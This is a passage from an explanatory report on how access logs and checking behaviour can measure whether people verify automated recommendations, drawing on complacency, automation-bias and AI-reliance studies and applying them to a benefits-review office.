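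Second-level activity had the clearest link to better choices. Its correlations with the number of suitable applicants chosen ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the strongest was for detail pages visited in the first task. Correlations for the chatbot transcripts were weaker, at 0.12 to 0.23, and most were not statistically significant. That makes sense, because the transcripts could not expose the planted errors. None of these correlations shows that opening another page would improve anyone's choice, since conscientious or capable people may both open more pages and choose better.

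The warning about errors had less consistent effects. In the first task, warned participants visited an average of 15.18 detail pages, compared with 8.32 in the control group. In the second task, they spent more time on the transcripts, clicked more there and visited more of them, although this extra effort could not uncover the errors. These four differences were the only significant ones among 18 comparisons (three indicators, three places in the dashboard and two tasks). Stressing responsibility made no significant difference to any indicator.

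Neither instruction significantly improved the choices. On average, warned participants picked 4.39 suitable applicants out of five in both tasks, while the control group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. These scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had also removed four people who were unusually fast in both tasks and may have been among those who checked least.

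The indicators sometimes point in opposite directions. These are the averages for the applicant overviews at the second level in the first task:

| | Control group | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 27.54 | 33.30 |
| Pages visited | 7.43 | 8.12 |
| Time | 234.35 s | 121.05 s |

The warned participants checked more than the control group when measured by clicks, but only about half as much when measured by time. Neither difference was statistically significant and people varied widely within each group, so chance may explain both. Warned participants may instead have moved on quickly to the detail pages, where they spent about 74 seconds against the control group's 48, but that accounts for only part of the gap in time. The pattern was similar but weaker in the second task, where warned participants made about 35 clicks against 29 and spent about 244 seconds against 285.

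If these differences were real, the measures of "verification intensity" would point in different directions here, and somebody would have to decide whether a careful check means opening more or staying longer. The time data from the first level are also hard to interpret. Participants who saw a single percentage spent 106 seconds there in the first task, compared with 181 for those who saw three ratings. Kupfer and colleagues note that the percentage may have contained too little information to be useful, or may have taken less time to read.

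All three indicators count studying a correctly rated applicant the same as studying one of the three applicants the system misjudged. A score based on a task analysis, such as a necessary-information share, would have avoided part of this problem, because it could have counted only the second-level pages that contained the missing requirements and the overlooked title.

### Matching the score to the claim

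Scores that support more specific claims about checking generally require the analyst to know more about the case.

| Score | Claim it can carry | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Access count | People were more or less active in the file than others using the same screen | That the layout and counting rule were the same |
| Different items opened | People opened this much of the file | How many items were available |
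| Relevant-information share | People looked broadly or narrowly across the useful evidence | Which items experts consider useful for each case |
| Necessary-information share | People opened, or failed to open, enough to confirm or refute the recommendation | Every combination of items that would settle the case |
| Critical item | If "no", people did not get the decisive fact from that item | Where the error was and which item exposes it |
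| View-time share | Open information took up this much of the task | Task time, idle time and how much other work the task involved |
| Time per opened item | People kept the same information open for longer in one situation than in another | How long the items take to read and which time the formula divides |

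## Deciding how much checking is enough

None of these scores has a set threshold for adequate checking. A reviewer who opens no panels on a claim may be careless, or may know that the system is almost never wrong about such claims and be saving time for harder ones. An evaluator has to work out how much checking the claim needed before calling the reviewer complacent.

According to Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued in 2000 that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying the best behaviour as a benchmark. A low rate of checking doesn't prove complacency, because the best rate may also be low. A missed failure doesn't prove it either, because someone with several displays can look at only one at a time, and will sometimes be looking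 at the wrong one even if they divide their attention as well as anyone could. In 2003, Moray called people who check at the best rate *eutactic*, and kept "complacent" for those who check less and "sceptical" for those who check more.

Moray and Inagaki also warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations). If the earnings panel takes twenty seconds to load and reviewers stop opening it, the office should probably fix the panel before disciplining the reviewers.

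### When a check pays

A short calculation gives the benchmark for a decision about a single recommendation. Suppose the reviewer will accept the recommendation unless a check finds a problem. Let *r* be the chance that the recommendation is right, *d* the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the loss from the time and effort spent checking.

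Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − r) × L. With a check, the reviewer spends c and still misses some errors, so the expected cost is c + (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is lower than the first when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of errors, each error costs £200, and each check takes £5 of the reviewer's time.

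| How often the system is right | Loss prevented per check | After the £5 cost | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £16.00 | +£11.00 | Check |
| 95% | £8.00 | +£3.00 | Check |
| About 96.9% | £5.00 | £0.00 | Either |
| 98% | £3.20 | −£1.80 | Skip |

A reviewer who never opens a panel is therefore complacent with the 95 per cent system and eutactic with the 98 per cent system, although the access count is zero in both cases. If an error costs £400 instead of £200, however, a check on the 98 per cent system prevents £6.40 of losses and becomes worth making.

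The calculation applies to a complete check, not to each click. A reviewer who opens only one of two necessary panels may spend half the time of a complete check and get almost none of the benefit, so a necessary-information share of 0.5 can be a worse use of time than a share of either 0 or 1.

Checks can also do harm, because people sometimes talk themselves out of good advice. Let *f* be the chance that a check leads the reviewer to reject a correct recommendation, and *M* the loss when that happens. The check now pays when

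(1 − r) × d × L − r × f × M > c

If f is 2 per cent and M is £100, a check on the 95 per cent system is worth £6.10 instead of £8, and the break-even point falls from about 96.9 to 95.7 per cent. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who checked answers against three paragraphs rejected about 16 per cent of the correct ones, if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. At that rate, wrong rejections would cost £15.20 per check on the 95 per cent system, so checking would do more harm than good even if it took no time. People would probably reject fewer correct answers if they knew the system was usually right. But an office that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate the benefit of checking.

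### A benchmark for watching gauges

Bagheri and Jamieson calculated a best rate of checking for a harder case, in which people monitor several things continuously. In their experiment, 24 people used a flight simulation in which they kept an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, managed the fuel in two tanks, and watched four engine gauges for malfunctions. Automation corrected either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, which left two or seven for the person to catch. Its reliability stayed the same throughout for some people and changed every block for others. Those whose automation was always highly reliable caught the smallest share of the malfunctions it missed, which looked like complacency.

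Bagheri and Jamieson ran pilot tests in which people looked at one display at a time to the beat of a metronome. For each task, they fitted a curve showing how performance worsened as the looks became less frequent. They then assumed that a person could make one look per second and searched for the division of looks that gave the best total performance. With the highly reliable automation, the best schedule was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The best schedule with the less reliable automation was almost the same.

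That seems to contradict the calculation for single recommendations, where a check becomes less valuable as the system improves, but Bagheri and Jamieson measured loss differently. They had told participants that the three tasks were equally important, so they scored the gauge task by the percentage of failures missed. Missing one failure out of two therefore counted 3.5 times as much as missing one out of seven. The reliable automation also failed 3.5 times less often, so the two effects cancelled out. If every missed failure had counted equally, the best schedule would have given the reliable gauges less attention. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that they accounted for the loss from "looking for nothing" only indirectly, through what a person might miss on the other displays.

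Eye-tracking data showed that the people with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often than the others at first but had caught up by the eighth of twelve blocks. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to grow as people get used to a reliable system. But the group had fallen short of the benchmark in the earlier blocks, so the conclusion depends on that expectation as well as on the benchmark. Participants in every group also tended to look at the aircraft too little and the fuel too much. An overall score would have shown that they were below their best, but not that they had neglected the automation.

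### Fewer requests and better answers

A standard for checking must consider results, because more activity can accompany worse decisions. In *Keep talking and nobody decides* (Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues, 2025), 99 people judged whether social media posts contained misinformation. Each person judged five posts with each of two chat assistants, both built on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo model. One assistant opened with a recommendation, such as that the post probably contained misinformation. The other opened by saying that there were many different opinions about the post and asking how it could help.

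| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts judged correctly | 82% | 76% |
| Messages sent per post | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.10 | 4.01 |

The differences in accuracy and messages were statistically significant, but the difference in trust was not. An auditor who treated messages as a sign of careful checking would have preferred the assistant that led to more mistakes.

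Mortaga and colleagues suggest that people who engaged more may have become less sure of themselves, or may have given their own opinion extra weight to justify the time they had spent. They didn't measure either effect. A simpler explanation is that the recommendations were useful and people had less need to ask questions. The study had no group without an assistant, and the paper doesn't report how many recommendations were wrong. If nearly all of them were right, then r was close to 1 and checking would have found few errors. The result therefore doesn't show that people can safely ask fewer questions of an assistant that is often wrong.

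### Who pays for the check

The office or the claimant bears the £200 loss in the calculation, but the reviewer falls behind when a check takes time. Suppose managers trace few errors back to individuals, so a reviewer expects an error to cost them the equivalent of £20. On the 95 per cent system, a check is then worth 80p to the reviewer and £8 to the office. If it still costs the reviewer £5 in time, they will skip it, and the office will find too few requests in its log.

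Experiments provide good evidence that people respond to effort and rewards in roughly this way. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people choose between relying on the AI and making the effort to engage with the task. Many researchers had instead blamed over-reliance on mental biases or misplaced trust. In the paper's five studies, a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

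In easy mazes, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not change over-reliance. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance more. In a study of 114 people, offering more money for a correct answer also reduced it. The last study found that people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the task was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

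These studies measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not which information they opened. Still, they suggest that a low access count may not reflect a fixed trait of the reviewer, since the same person might check more with a lighter caseload or a faster screen. But quicker checks can also miss more errors. People checked faster with the AI-written explanations that Irons and colleagues tested than with the three paragraphs, but caught only about half as many wrong answers. Halving d halves the loss that a check prevents, which can cancel out the benefit of the time saved.

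### Learning how often the system is right

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows r. In practice, people usually have to estimate it from experience, which can mislead them. Suppose a reviewer carefully checks 50 recommendations and catches 80 per cent of any errors. The chance of finding nothing wrong is 13 per cent with the 95 per cent system and 45 per cent with the 98 per cent system. A clean run of 50 checks could therefore come from either system, although the reviewer should check one and not the other. A reviewer who stops checking after such a run also stops collecting evidence, apart from the occasional appeal.

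Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, describes a similar problem with cars. Drivers see cruise control working every day and can form a fairly good idea of what it does, though they may still expect too much of it in slightly unfamiliar traffic. Most drivers never see automatic emergency braking work, so they have almost nothing to base their trust on. Inagaki adds that drivers have little to gain from relying on emergency braking, because it acts for only a few seconds and frees no time for anything else. Those few seconds also leave the driver no realistic chance to intervene, so d in the calculation is close to zero and watching the system closely would prevent very little.

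Past success can mislead people even when the danger is obvious. Aerossurance describes a near miss involving a team of railway workers near Doncaster in May 2015. The team had safely walked back from their work site while trains were still running. After lunch they assumed they could do it again, though one safe walk is very little evidence of the chance of being hit by a train.

The same article reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, proposed replacing the label "complacency" with separate questions about whether people saw the risk and whether they accepted it. This distinction is useful for a benefits office. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the system is right 99 per cent of the time needs better information, but repeating the true figure won't help a reviewer who already knows it is 95 per cent and skips checks because of a daily target.

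An office can estimate r much better than any one reviewer can. If 20 reviewers each check 50 recommendations, they should find about 40 errors in the 95 per cent system and 16 in the 98 per cent system, a clear enough difference to act on. The office has to draw these recommendations at random, because reviewers who choose their own will tend to check suspicious claims, making the system seem worse than it is.

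### Errors that cluster

Even a correct figure for average accuracy can lead to the wrong decision about how much to check. Suppose the system is right on 98 per cent of 1,000 claims, but 11 of its 20 errors are among the 100 claims where the household has recently changed. The system is right on only 89 per cent of those claims, and checking one prevents an average loss of £17.60. It is right on 99 per cent of the other 900, and checking one prevents an average loss of £1.60.

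| Policy | Claims checked | Net result of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | £0 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | −£1,800 |
| Check 100 claims at random | 100 | −£180 on average |
| Check the 100 claims with a household change | 100 | +£1,260 |

The last two policies produce the same number of checks, so an analyst can't tell from the total which one a reviewer followed. To judge the reviewer, the analyst needs to know which claims the reviewer checked and what evidence was available beforehand that those claims were risky.

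Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation for decisions in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's *reliance level* as how often the person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own initial judgement. They call the harm from following it too often or too rarely *reliance loss*, and the harm from following it in the wrong cases *discrimination loss*.

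Suppose a reviewer and the system disagree on 100 claims, half of which involve a household change. The system is right on 45 of the 50 ordinary claims and 15 of the 50 with a change, and the reviewer's first judgement is right on the rest. Always following the system gives 60 correct decisions, and always following the reviewer gives 40. If the kind of claim is the only clue to who is right, the best policy is to follow the system on ordinary claims and the reviewer on the others, which gives 80. Combining the two can therefore add at most 20 correct decisions compared with always following the system.

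The reviewer follows the system on 70 claims, 45 ordinary ones and 25 with a change. On average, that gives 66 correct decisions. Someone who followed the system on the best possible choice of 70 claims would get 72. The gap between 80 and 72 is the reliance loss, and the gap between 72 and 66 is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of 20, giving 0.4 and 0.3.

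Applying this method to an earlier experiment on law school admission questions gave a different explanation of the results. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat nearly everything they did. Even an ideal combination of human and AI judgement would have scored only slightly higher, so careful checking could have improved the results very little.

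This method needs the correct answer and a record of the person's judgement before they saw the advice, and most office logs contain neither. It also leaves out the cost of checking, because Guo and colleagues score only the decisions, comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who takes in all the available information perfectly. A reviewer who sensibly skips a £5 check worth £3.20 would still score lower whenever an error got through.

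Other measures of reliance also leave out the time spent checking. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares two such measures, the appropriateness view, which uses proportions to summarise how people change their decisions after seeing advice, and the dominance view, which uses odds ratios. Under the appropriateness view, reliance is also appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, a condition the hotel reviewers would have struggled to meet.

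### Fixed standards

Many offices would skip these calculations and set a rule, such as opening both earnings and savings before any financial refusal. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, that rule may require checks that cost more than they save. In that case, a reviewer who skips those checks is complacent by the office's standard but eutactic (checking the right amount) by the economic one, so anyone who reports complacency from a log has to say which standard they used.

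There are still good reasons for a fixed rule. A claimant who is about to lose housing support may be owed a decision by someone who has read their evidence, whether or not reading it saves money. The law may require this too, as Kupfer and colleagues argue, and an office can't drop a legal duty because the average check loses £1.80. Fixed rules also protect people with unusual circumstances. If reviewers skip every claim in a category where the recommendations are 99 per cent accurate, no reviewer will catch the errors in the remaining 1 per cent.

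Requiring a check is also safer when an error could cause a very large loss. If an error would cost £1 million and the other figures stay the same, a check is worth its cost unless the system makes fewer than one error in 160,000 cases. Even if every error came to light, an office would need about 480,000 cases without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below that. Few offices could collect that much evidence before the software changed.

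The main argument against fixed rules is that reviewers' time is limited. Reviewing 1,000 claims at £5 each costs £5,000, and the same money might pay for longer checks on the claims where errors cluster, or for phone calls to employers. Requiring a check also guarantees only that reviewers open the panels. If an office requires two clicks on every claim, reviewers will probably comply, and the office will then learn much less from its access counts about who is checking carefully.

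An office can use both approaches. It might require a full check before any refusal, also require checks on a random sample of other claims to keep its estimate of r up to date, and let reviewers use their judgement on the rest. The log would then need to record which rule applied to each claim, because an access count of zero would mean the reviewer had skipped a required check on a refusal, but could be sensible on a routine award.

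## Does opening the information prevent errors?

If information requests show vigilance, people who open more of the available information should catch more wrong recommendations. Most of the evidence on this comes from AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, and from an experiment on electronic prescribing.

### Checking a diagnosis in AutoCAMS

AutoCAMS simulates the air supply of a spacecraft cabin. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Occasionally a valve leaks, a sensor gives false readings, or some other part fails. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the fault continues.

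The operator also has two smaller jobs, noting the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention, as these do.

In most of the experiments, an automated aid gives a diagnosis along with the alarm. To check the diagnosis, the operator clicks on tanks, flow meters and graphs, and compares the readings with the pattern the diagnosis implies. The participants were engineering students who had spent hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it.

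### Errors after incomplete checks

In a study by Bahner and colleagues, an automated aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of a 100-minute session, after diagnosing 11 faults correctly and missing two. Of the 23 students, 17 followed the wrong diagnosis, and about 80 per cent of those 17 had not opened all the readings that would have shown it was wrong.

Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who later followed it. An auditor who saw only this early part of the log could have made a reasonable guess about which students were at risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

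A similar experiment from 2008 had a much lower error rate. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of its participants followed a wrong diagnosis. They also report that in both experiments, only a minority of the people who had checked everything necessary made this error.

The results are less consistent for the two faults that the aid missed. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18 per cent of the students who had seen it miss faults in training failed to notice the fault, compared with 80 per cent of the others. At the second missed fault, the difference was much smaller (18 and 22 per cent), probably because by then everyone had experienced a miss.

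The students with that training had also made more requests in quiet periods, so at the group level, more clicking went with catching more. But when Bahner and colleagues compared individuals, those who noticed the first missed fault had not made significantly more requests than those who overlooked it. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is also possible that experiencing a miss helped in a way that click counts don't measure, for example by making students take an odd reading seriously.

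People who followed the wrong diagnosis were no worse than the others at noticing faults the system missed, and they made about as many requests in quiet periods. This is a reason not to give each person a single vigilance score. For example, a benefits reviewer who carefully checks every refusal may still overlook an out-of-date rent figure that the system never flagged.

### Errors after complete checks

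The next AutoCAMS experiments were harder to reconcile with the vigilance interpretation. In the first, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 students into four equal groups. One group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the steps to take, and the fourth had one that carried out those steps once the student approved them.

The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aid was available in the middle three blocks and diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. Students with an aid ordered the right repair first time for nearly all of them, while the unaided group did so for 91 per cent. At the end of the fourth block, a seventh fault occurred and the aid misdiagnosed it.

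Up to that point, an auditor reading the logs would have had little reason to worry. The relevant-information share fell from block to block, but the necessary-information share stayed near 93.5 per cent. It was 97.6 per cent for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the hardest.

Yet 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The three kinds of aid did not differ significantly, with six, seven and five of 14 students following it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

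Of the 18, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong, and only seven had left out part of the check. The necessary-information share did not differ significantly between students who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it. One reason may be that nearly everyone in this experiment checked nearly everything, so incomplete checks could explain fewer of the errors. Checking varied much more in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, where people opened only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings.

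Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis did differ from those who followed it in how long they spent on each reading. While the aid was right, both groups spent equally long. At the wrong diagnosis, those who caught it slowed down sharply, while the others kept to their usual pace.

We can't conclude that looking longer prevents errors, because the extra seconds may be a result of noticing the problem. Someone who sees a nitrogen flow that doesn't fit the diagnosis will naturally stop to think about it. The extra seconds also appeared only once the aid had failed, so view times from the earlier blocks would not have identified the students who were about to make a mistake.

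### Asking people what they had opened

Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 students had opened the readings without taking in what they showed, but could not confirm this from the log. They ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the aid that carried out repairs on approval. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a final wrong diagnosis. The student then had to say what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

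Reichenbach and colleagues, who first reported this experiment, used the answers to divide the errors into three kinds. In an incomplete check, the student had not opened all the necessary readings. In a check without awareness, the student had opened them all but could not report what they showed. In the third kind, the student could report the contradiction but had discounted it and followed the aid anyway.

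Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the information needed to check it, and five had. Only one of those five could describe the contradictory readings, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much too low. The fifth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

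The experiment also varied students' earlier experience with the aid. Two of the 44 students who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session followed the aid's wrong diagnosis of the final fault, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly raise the risk of this error. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 made it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20.

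Students' checking also stayed steady while their trust changed. In the longer sessions, their trust ratings dropped after the early failure and slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they opened about 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout.

### How much the small numbers settle

These experiments do not reliably show that about half of such errors follow a complete check. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in the table show roughly how far each true share might be from the observed one. They use the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

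| | Number | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: errors made after a complete check | 11 of 18 | 61% | 39% to 80% |
| Second experiment: errors made after a complete check | 5 of 11 | 45% | 21% to 72% |
| Second experiment: complete checkers who erred and could not recall the readings | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |

The first two results are compatible with each other and with a true share of either two fifths or two thirds. They make it unlikely that complete checks before an error are rare, at least among trained students in this simulation. The direct evidence that people looked at the information without taking it in comes from only four students.

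Another limitation is that these shares are the proportion of errors that followed a complete check, while an auditor would want to know how often a complete check fails to catch an error. The published counts are enough to calculate a lower limit for that rate. In the first experiment, 24 students with an aid rejected the wrong diagnosis. Even if all 24 had checked completely, 11 of the 35 complete checkers, or 31 per cent, would have made the error. The same calculation for the second experiment gives five of 82, or 6 per cent. The gap between these figures is a good reason not to apply either to a benefits office.

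### Checking when short of sleep

If the number of requests reflects how alert people are, it should fall when they are exhausted. Another AutoCAMS experiment tested this with 32 engineering students, who each worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first. The aid's only wrong diagnosis came near the end of the second session, so 16 students saw it during the day and 16 at night.

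The researchers thought tired people might rely on the aid to save effort, or might check more because they no longer trusted themselves to avoid mistakes.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students checked more at night, rated the work as more effortful, and responded more slowly to the icon. They seem to have protected the main task by working harder at it and giving less attention to a side task. The researchers suggest that some of the extra checking may also have been a way of staying awake. Even if it was, the checking still did some good, since far fewer students made the error.

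A high access count is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is alert, because a reviewer who opens more panels at the end of a long shift may be compensating for tiredness. However, one sleepless night in a laboratory is very different from months of night shifts, and these students were not badly impaired. Their average reaction time on a standard test rose only from 293 to 309 milliseconds.

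This experiment also gave the vigilance explanation some of its best support. Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, the nine who caught it had opened every necessary reading, while the seven who followed it had opened an average of 61.5 per cent. Those seven had already been checking less during the preceding faults. Incomplete checks were much more prominent here than in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which used the same simulation and two of the same aids.

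### Opening the right drug reference

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) first reported a larger test, the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. In some scenarios, the system correctly warned about the one dangerous medicine. In others, it missed that medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In a third set, the alerts were switched off, and the students knew this.

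The experimenters told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, to "always double check" with the built-in drug reference, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, a later analysis of the same experiment, compares the errors with the access log. The table shows how often students made an error, depending on whether they had opened the reference page that would have helped them avoid it. Each student contributed up to two scenarios to each row.

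| Situation and error | Page opened | Page not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts off: prescribed the dangerous medicine | 35.4% of 113 | 57.5% of 127 |
| Correct alert: prescribed the dangerous medicine | 7.5% of 106 | 9.0% of 134 |
| Missing alert: prescribed the dangerous medicine | 45.9% of 37 | 82.8% of 203 |
| False alarm: withheld the safe medicine | 45.9% of 111 | 82.8% of 116 |

The identical percentages in the last two rows are a coincidence. In both situations the system was wrong, and students who had not opened the reference page made the error far more often than those who had. When the alert was correct, opening the page made no detectable difference, because the alert had already warned students of the danger.

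But students who had opened the page that contradicted a false alarm still obeyed the alarm 45.9 per cent of the time.

The alerts also changed which pages students opened. With alerts off, they opened the page for the dangerous medicine in 47 per cent of scenarios. When alerts were on but the system gave none for that medicine, they did so in 15 per cent. In those same scenarios, they opened the page for the medicine with the false alarm about half the time, so they were still checking, but mostly where the system had raised an alert.

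This drop in checking accounts for only part of the harm. Students missed dangerous medicines in 47.1 per cent of scenarios with alerts off and in 77.1 per cent when the system wrongly stayed silent, an increase of 30 percentage points. The drop in checking alone would have raised the total to about 54 per cent, an increase of 7 points, if students who opened the page and those who didn't had each kept the error rates seen with alerts off. If the silent system's error rates are used instead, the drop accounts for about 12 points.

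Most of the increase therefore came from higher error rates among students with the same log entry. Students who skipped the reference may have thought harder about the medicine when alerts were off, and may have taken the absence of an alert to mean it was safe when alerts were on. This calculation does not establish cause, because students chose whether to open a page, and the kind of student who did so may have changed between conditions.

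The time data show the same pattern as the clicks, but weakly. Among students who opened any reference, those who prescribed the dangerous medicine had references open for 24.7 per cent of the task, compared with 28.4 per cent for those who avoided the error. The figures were 23.6 per cent for students who obeyed a false alarm and 29.7 per cent for those who did not.

Both differences were statistically significant but small, at roughly 6 and 10 seconds in a typical scenario with three medicines. These times include every reference a student opened, so they don't show how long anyone spent on the relevant page. View time was 34 per cent with alerts off, 26.6 per cent with incorrect alerts and 18.2 per cent with correct ones.

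The recent experiments with AI answers fit this pattern. In the 2025 experiment with factual questions, many people who opened a source were still wrong when the AI was wrong. The same was true of many people who opened the evidence in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

### Other explanations for looking without seeing

A person who opens the contradictory evidence and still makes the error may have understood it and decided to trust the system anyway. If so, they should notice the conflict, probably spend longer on it, and be able to describe it afterwards. In AutoCAMS, students who followed the wrong diagnosis didn't slow down, and only one of the five questioned after a complete check could describe the conflict. People do sometimes discount evidence they have understood, but that doesn't seem to explain most of these cases.

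This explanation is harder to rule out in the prescribing experiment, which had no memory test. A student who reads that a medicine is safe but sees a red alert against it may leave it out as a precaution. That would go against the instructions, but it would be natural for a trainee doctor. The reference page also indicates safety only by listing no danger, which is less convincing than a clear statement that the medicine is safe. Some students did correctly infer safety from the lack of a warning. Lyell and colleagues quote one who overrode a false alarm because the reference listed no interaction.

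Misunderstanding could also explain the errors, but students in AutoCAMS who worked without an aid could evidently interpret the readings. Only one of 14 got the critical fault wrong, compared with 18 of 42 with an aid.

In the prescribing experiment, misunderstanding the information probably matters much more. Students who had opened the right page still prescribed the dangerous medicine 35.4 per cent of the time with the alerts off, when no alert could have misled them. The rate was 45.9 per cent when the system was on but silent. Treating the scenarios as independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 points lower with the silent system to 29 points higher, so the data can't show that it made these students more likely to prescribe the medicine. More than half of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and some may not have connected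 a warning on the page with a detail in the patient's history.

Difficulty with the page is a weaker explanation for obeying false alarms. With alerts off, students wrongly left out the same kind of safe medicine in about 8 per cent of scenarios. The alarm must have been the main cause of the remaining errors, whether by distracting students from what the page said or by making them cautious.

The AutoCAMS memory test shows that three students did not remember the low nitrogen flow, but it does not show that they never noticed it. Students answered after making their decision, so these three may have reported a normal flow because they inferred it from the diagnosis they had just accepted. They could have seen the low figure, not realized it mattered, and forgotten it within seconds. Students who noticed that the figure contradicted the diagnosis had a good reason to remember it.

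Habit may be the most useful explanation because it accounts for both the clicks and the errors. After 18 correct diagnoses, a student knows which three meters to open for a leaking valve and can do it while thinking about something else. That fits the findings that the share of necessary information opened stayed steady, the share of relevant information opened fell, and the pace did not change at the critical fault. Manzey and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for looking without seeing, that these students kept checking as their training required but had stopped paying attention to what they found.

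Some independent evidence suggests that attention was involved in prescribing too. In another analysis of the experiment, students who missed a dangerous medicine had put less mental effort into the task than those who caught it. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports no such difference for false alarms. This fits the idea that inattention explains many of the missed dangers, while caution explains some of the obedience to false alarms.

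### Missing and recorded requests

Suppose an auditor knows that the prescribing system raised a false alarm and wants to estimate the probability that the student obeyed it. Without the access log, the best estimate is 65 per cent, the overall rate. The estimate rises to 83 per cent if the log shows that the student never opened the reference page, and falls to 46 per cent if it shows that the student did.

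A missing request and a recorded one move the auditor's estimate by similar amounts. But a missing request leaves the auditor fairly sure that the student made the error, while a recorded request leaves the probability close to 50%. The AutoCAMS results suggest that even someone who makes every request may barely be paying attention.

These estimates apply only when the system is wrong, and an office usually doesn't know when that is. Suppose the benefits system recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers open the decisive panel on half of the claims, regardless of whether the recommendation is wrong, and miss errors at the same rates as the students who faced a false alarm. About 21 wrong refusals would go through among the 500 claims where nobody opened the panel, compared with about 11 among the other 500. About 96 per cent of the refusals made without opening the panel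 would therefore be correct. An unopened panel is a good reason to look at a claim again, but very weak evidence that the decision was wrong.

If the office made reviewers open the panel every time, and the extra openings worked as well as the voluntary ones, about 23 of the 50 wrong refusals would still go through. The real number would probably be higher, because a reviewer who opens a panel only to satisfy a rule has less reason to read it.

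## Does a request for information show distrust?

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation has a good reason to request more information. Suppose a reviewer believes that the benefits system is right about 98 per cent of refusals. On the earlier figures, a £5 check then prevents an average loss of only £3.20, so the reviewer usually skips it. Now suppose the system recommends refusing a claimant for earning too much, but the reviewer remembers the claimant phoning last week to say that their job had ended. If the reviewer now thinks the recommendation is 90 per cent likely to be right, a check prevents an average loss of £16, so the reviewer opens the earnings panel. An analyst who took that request as a sign of doubt would be correct.

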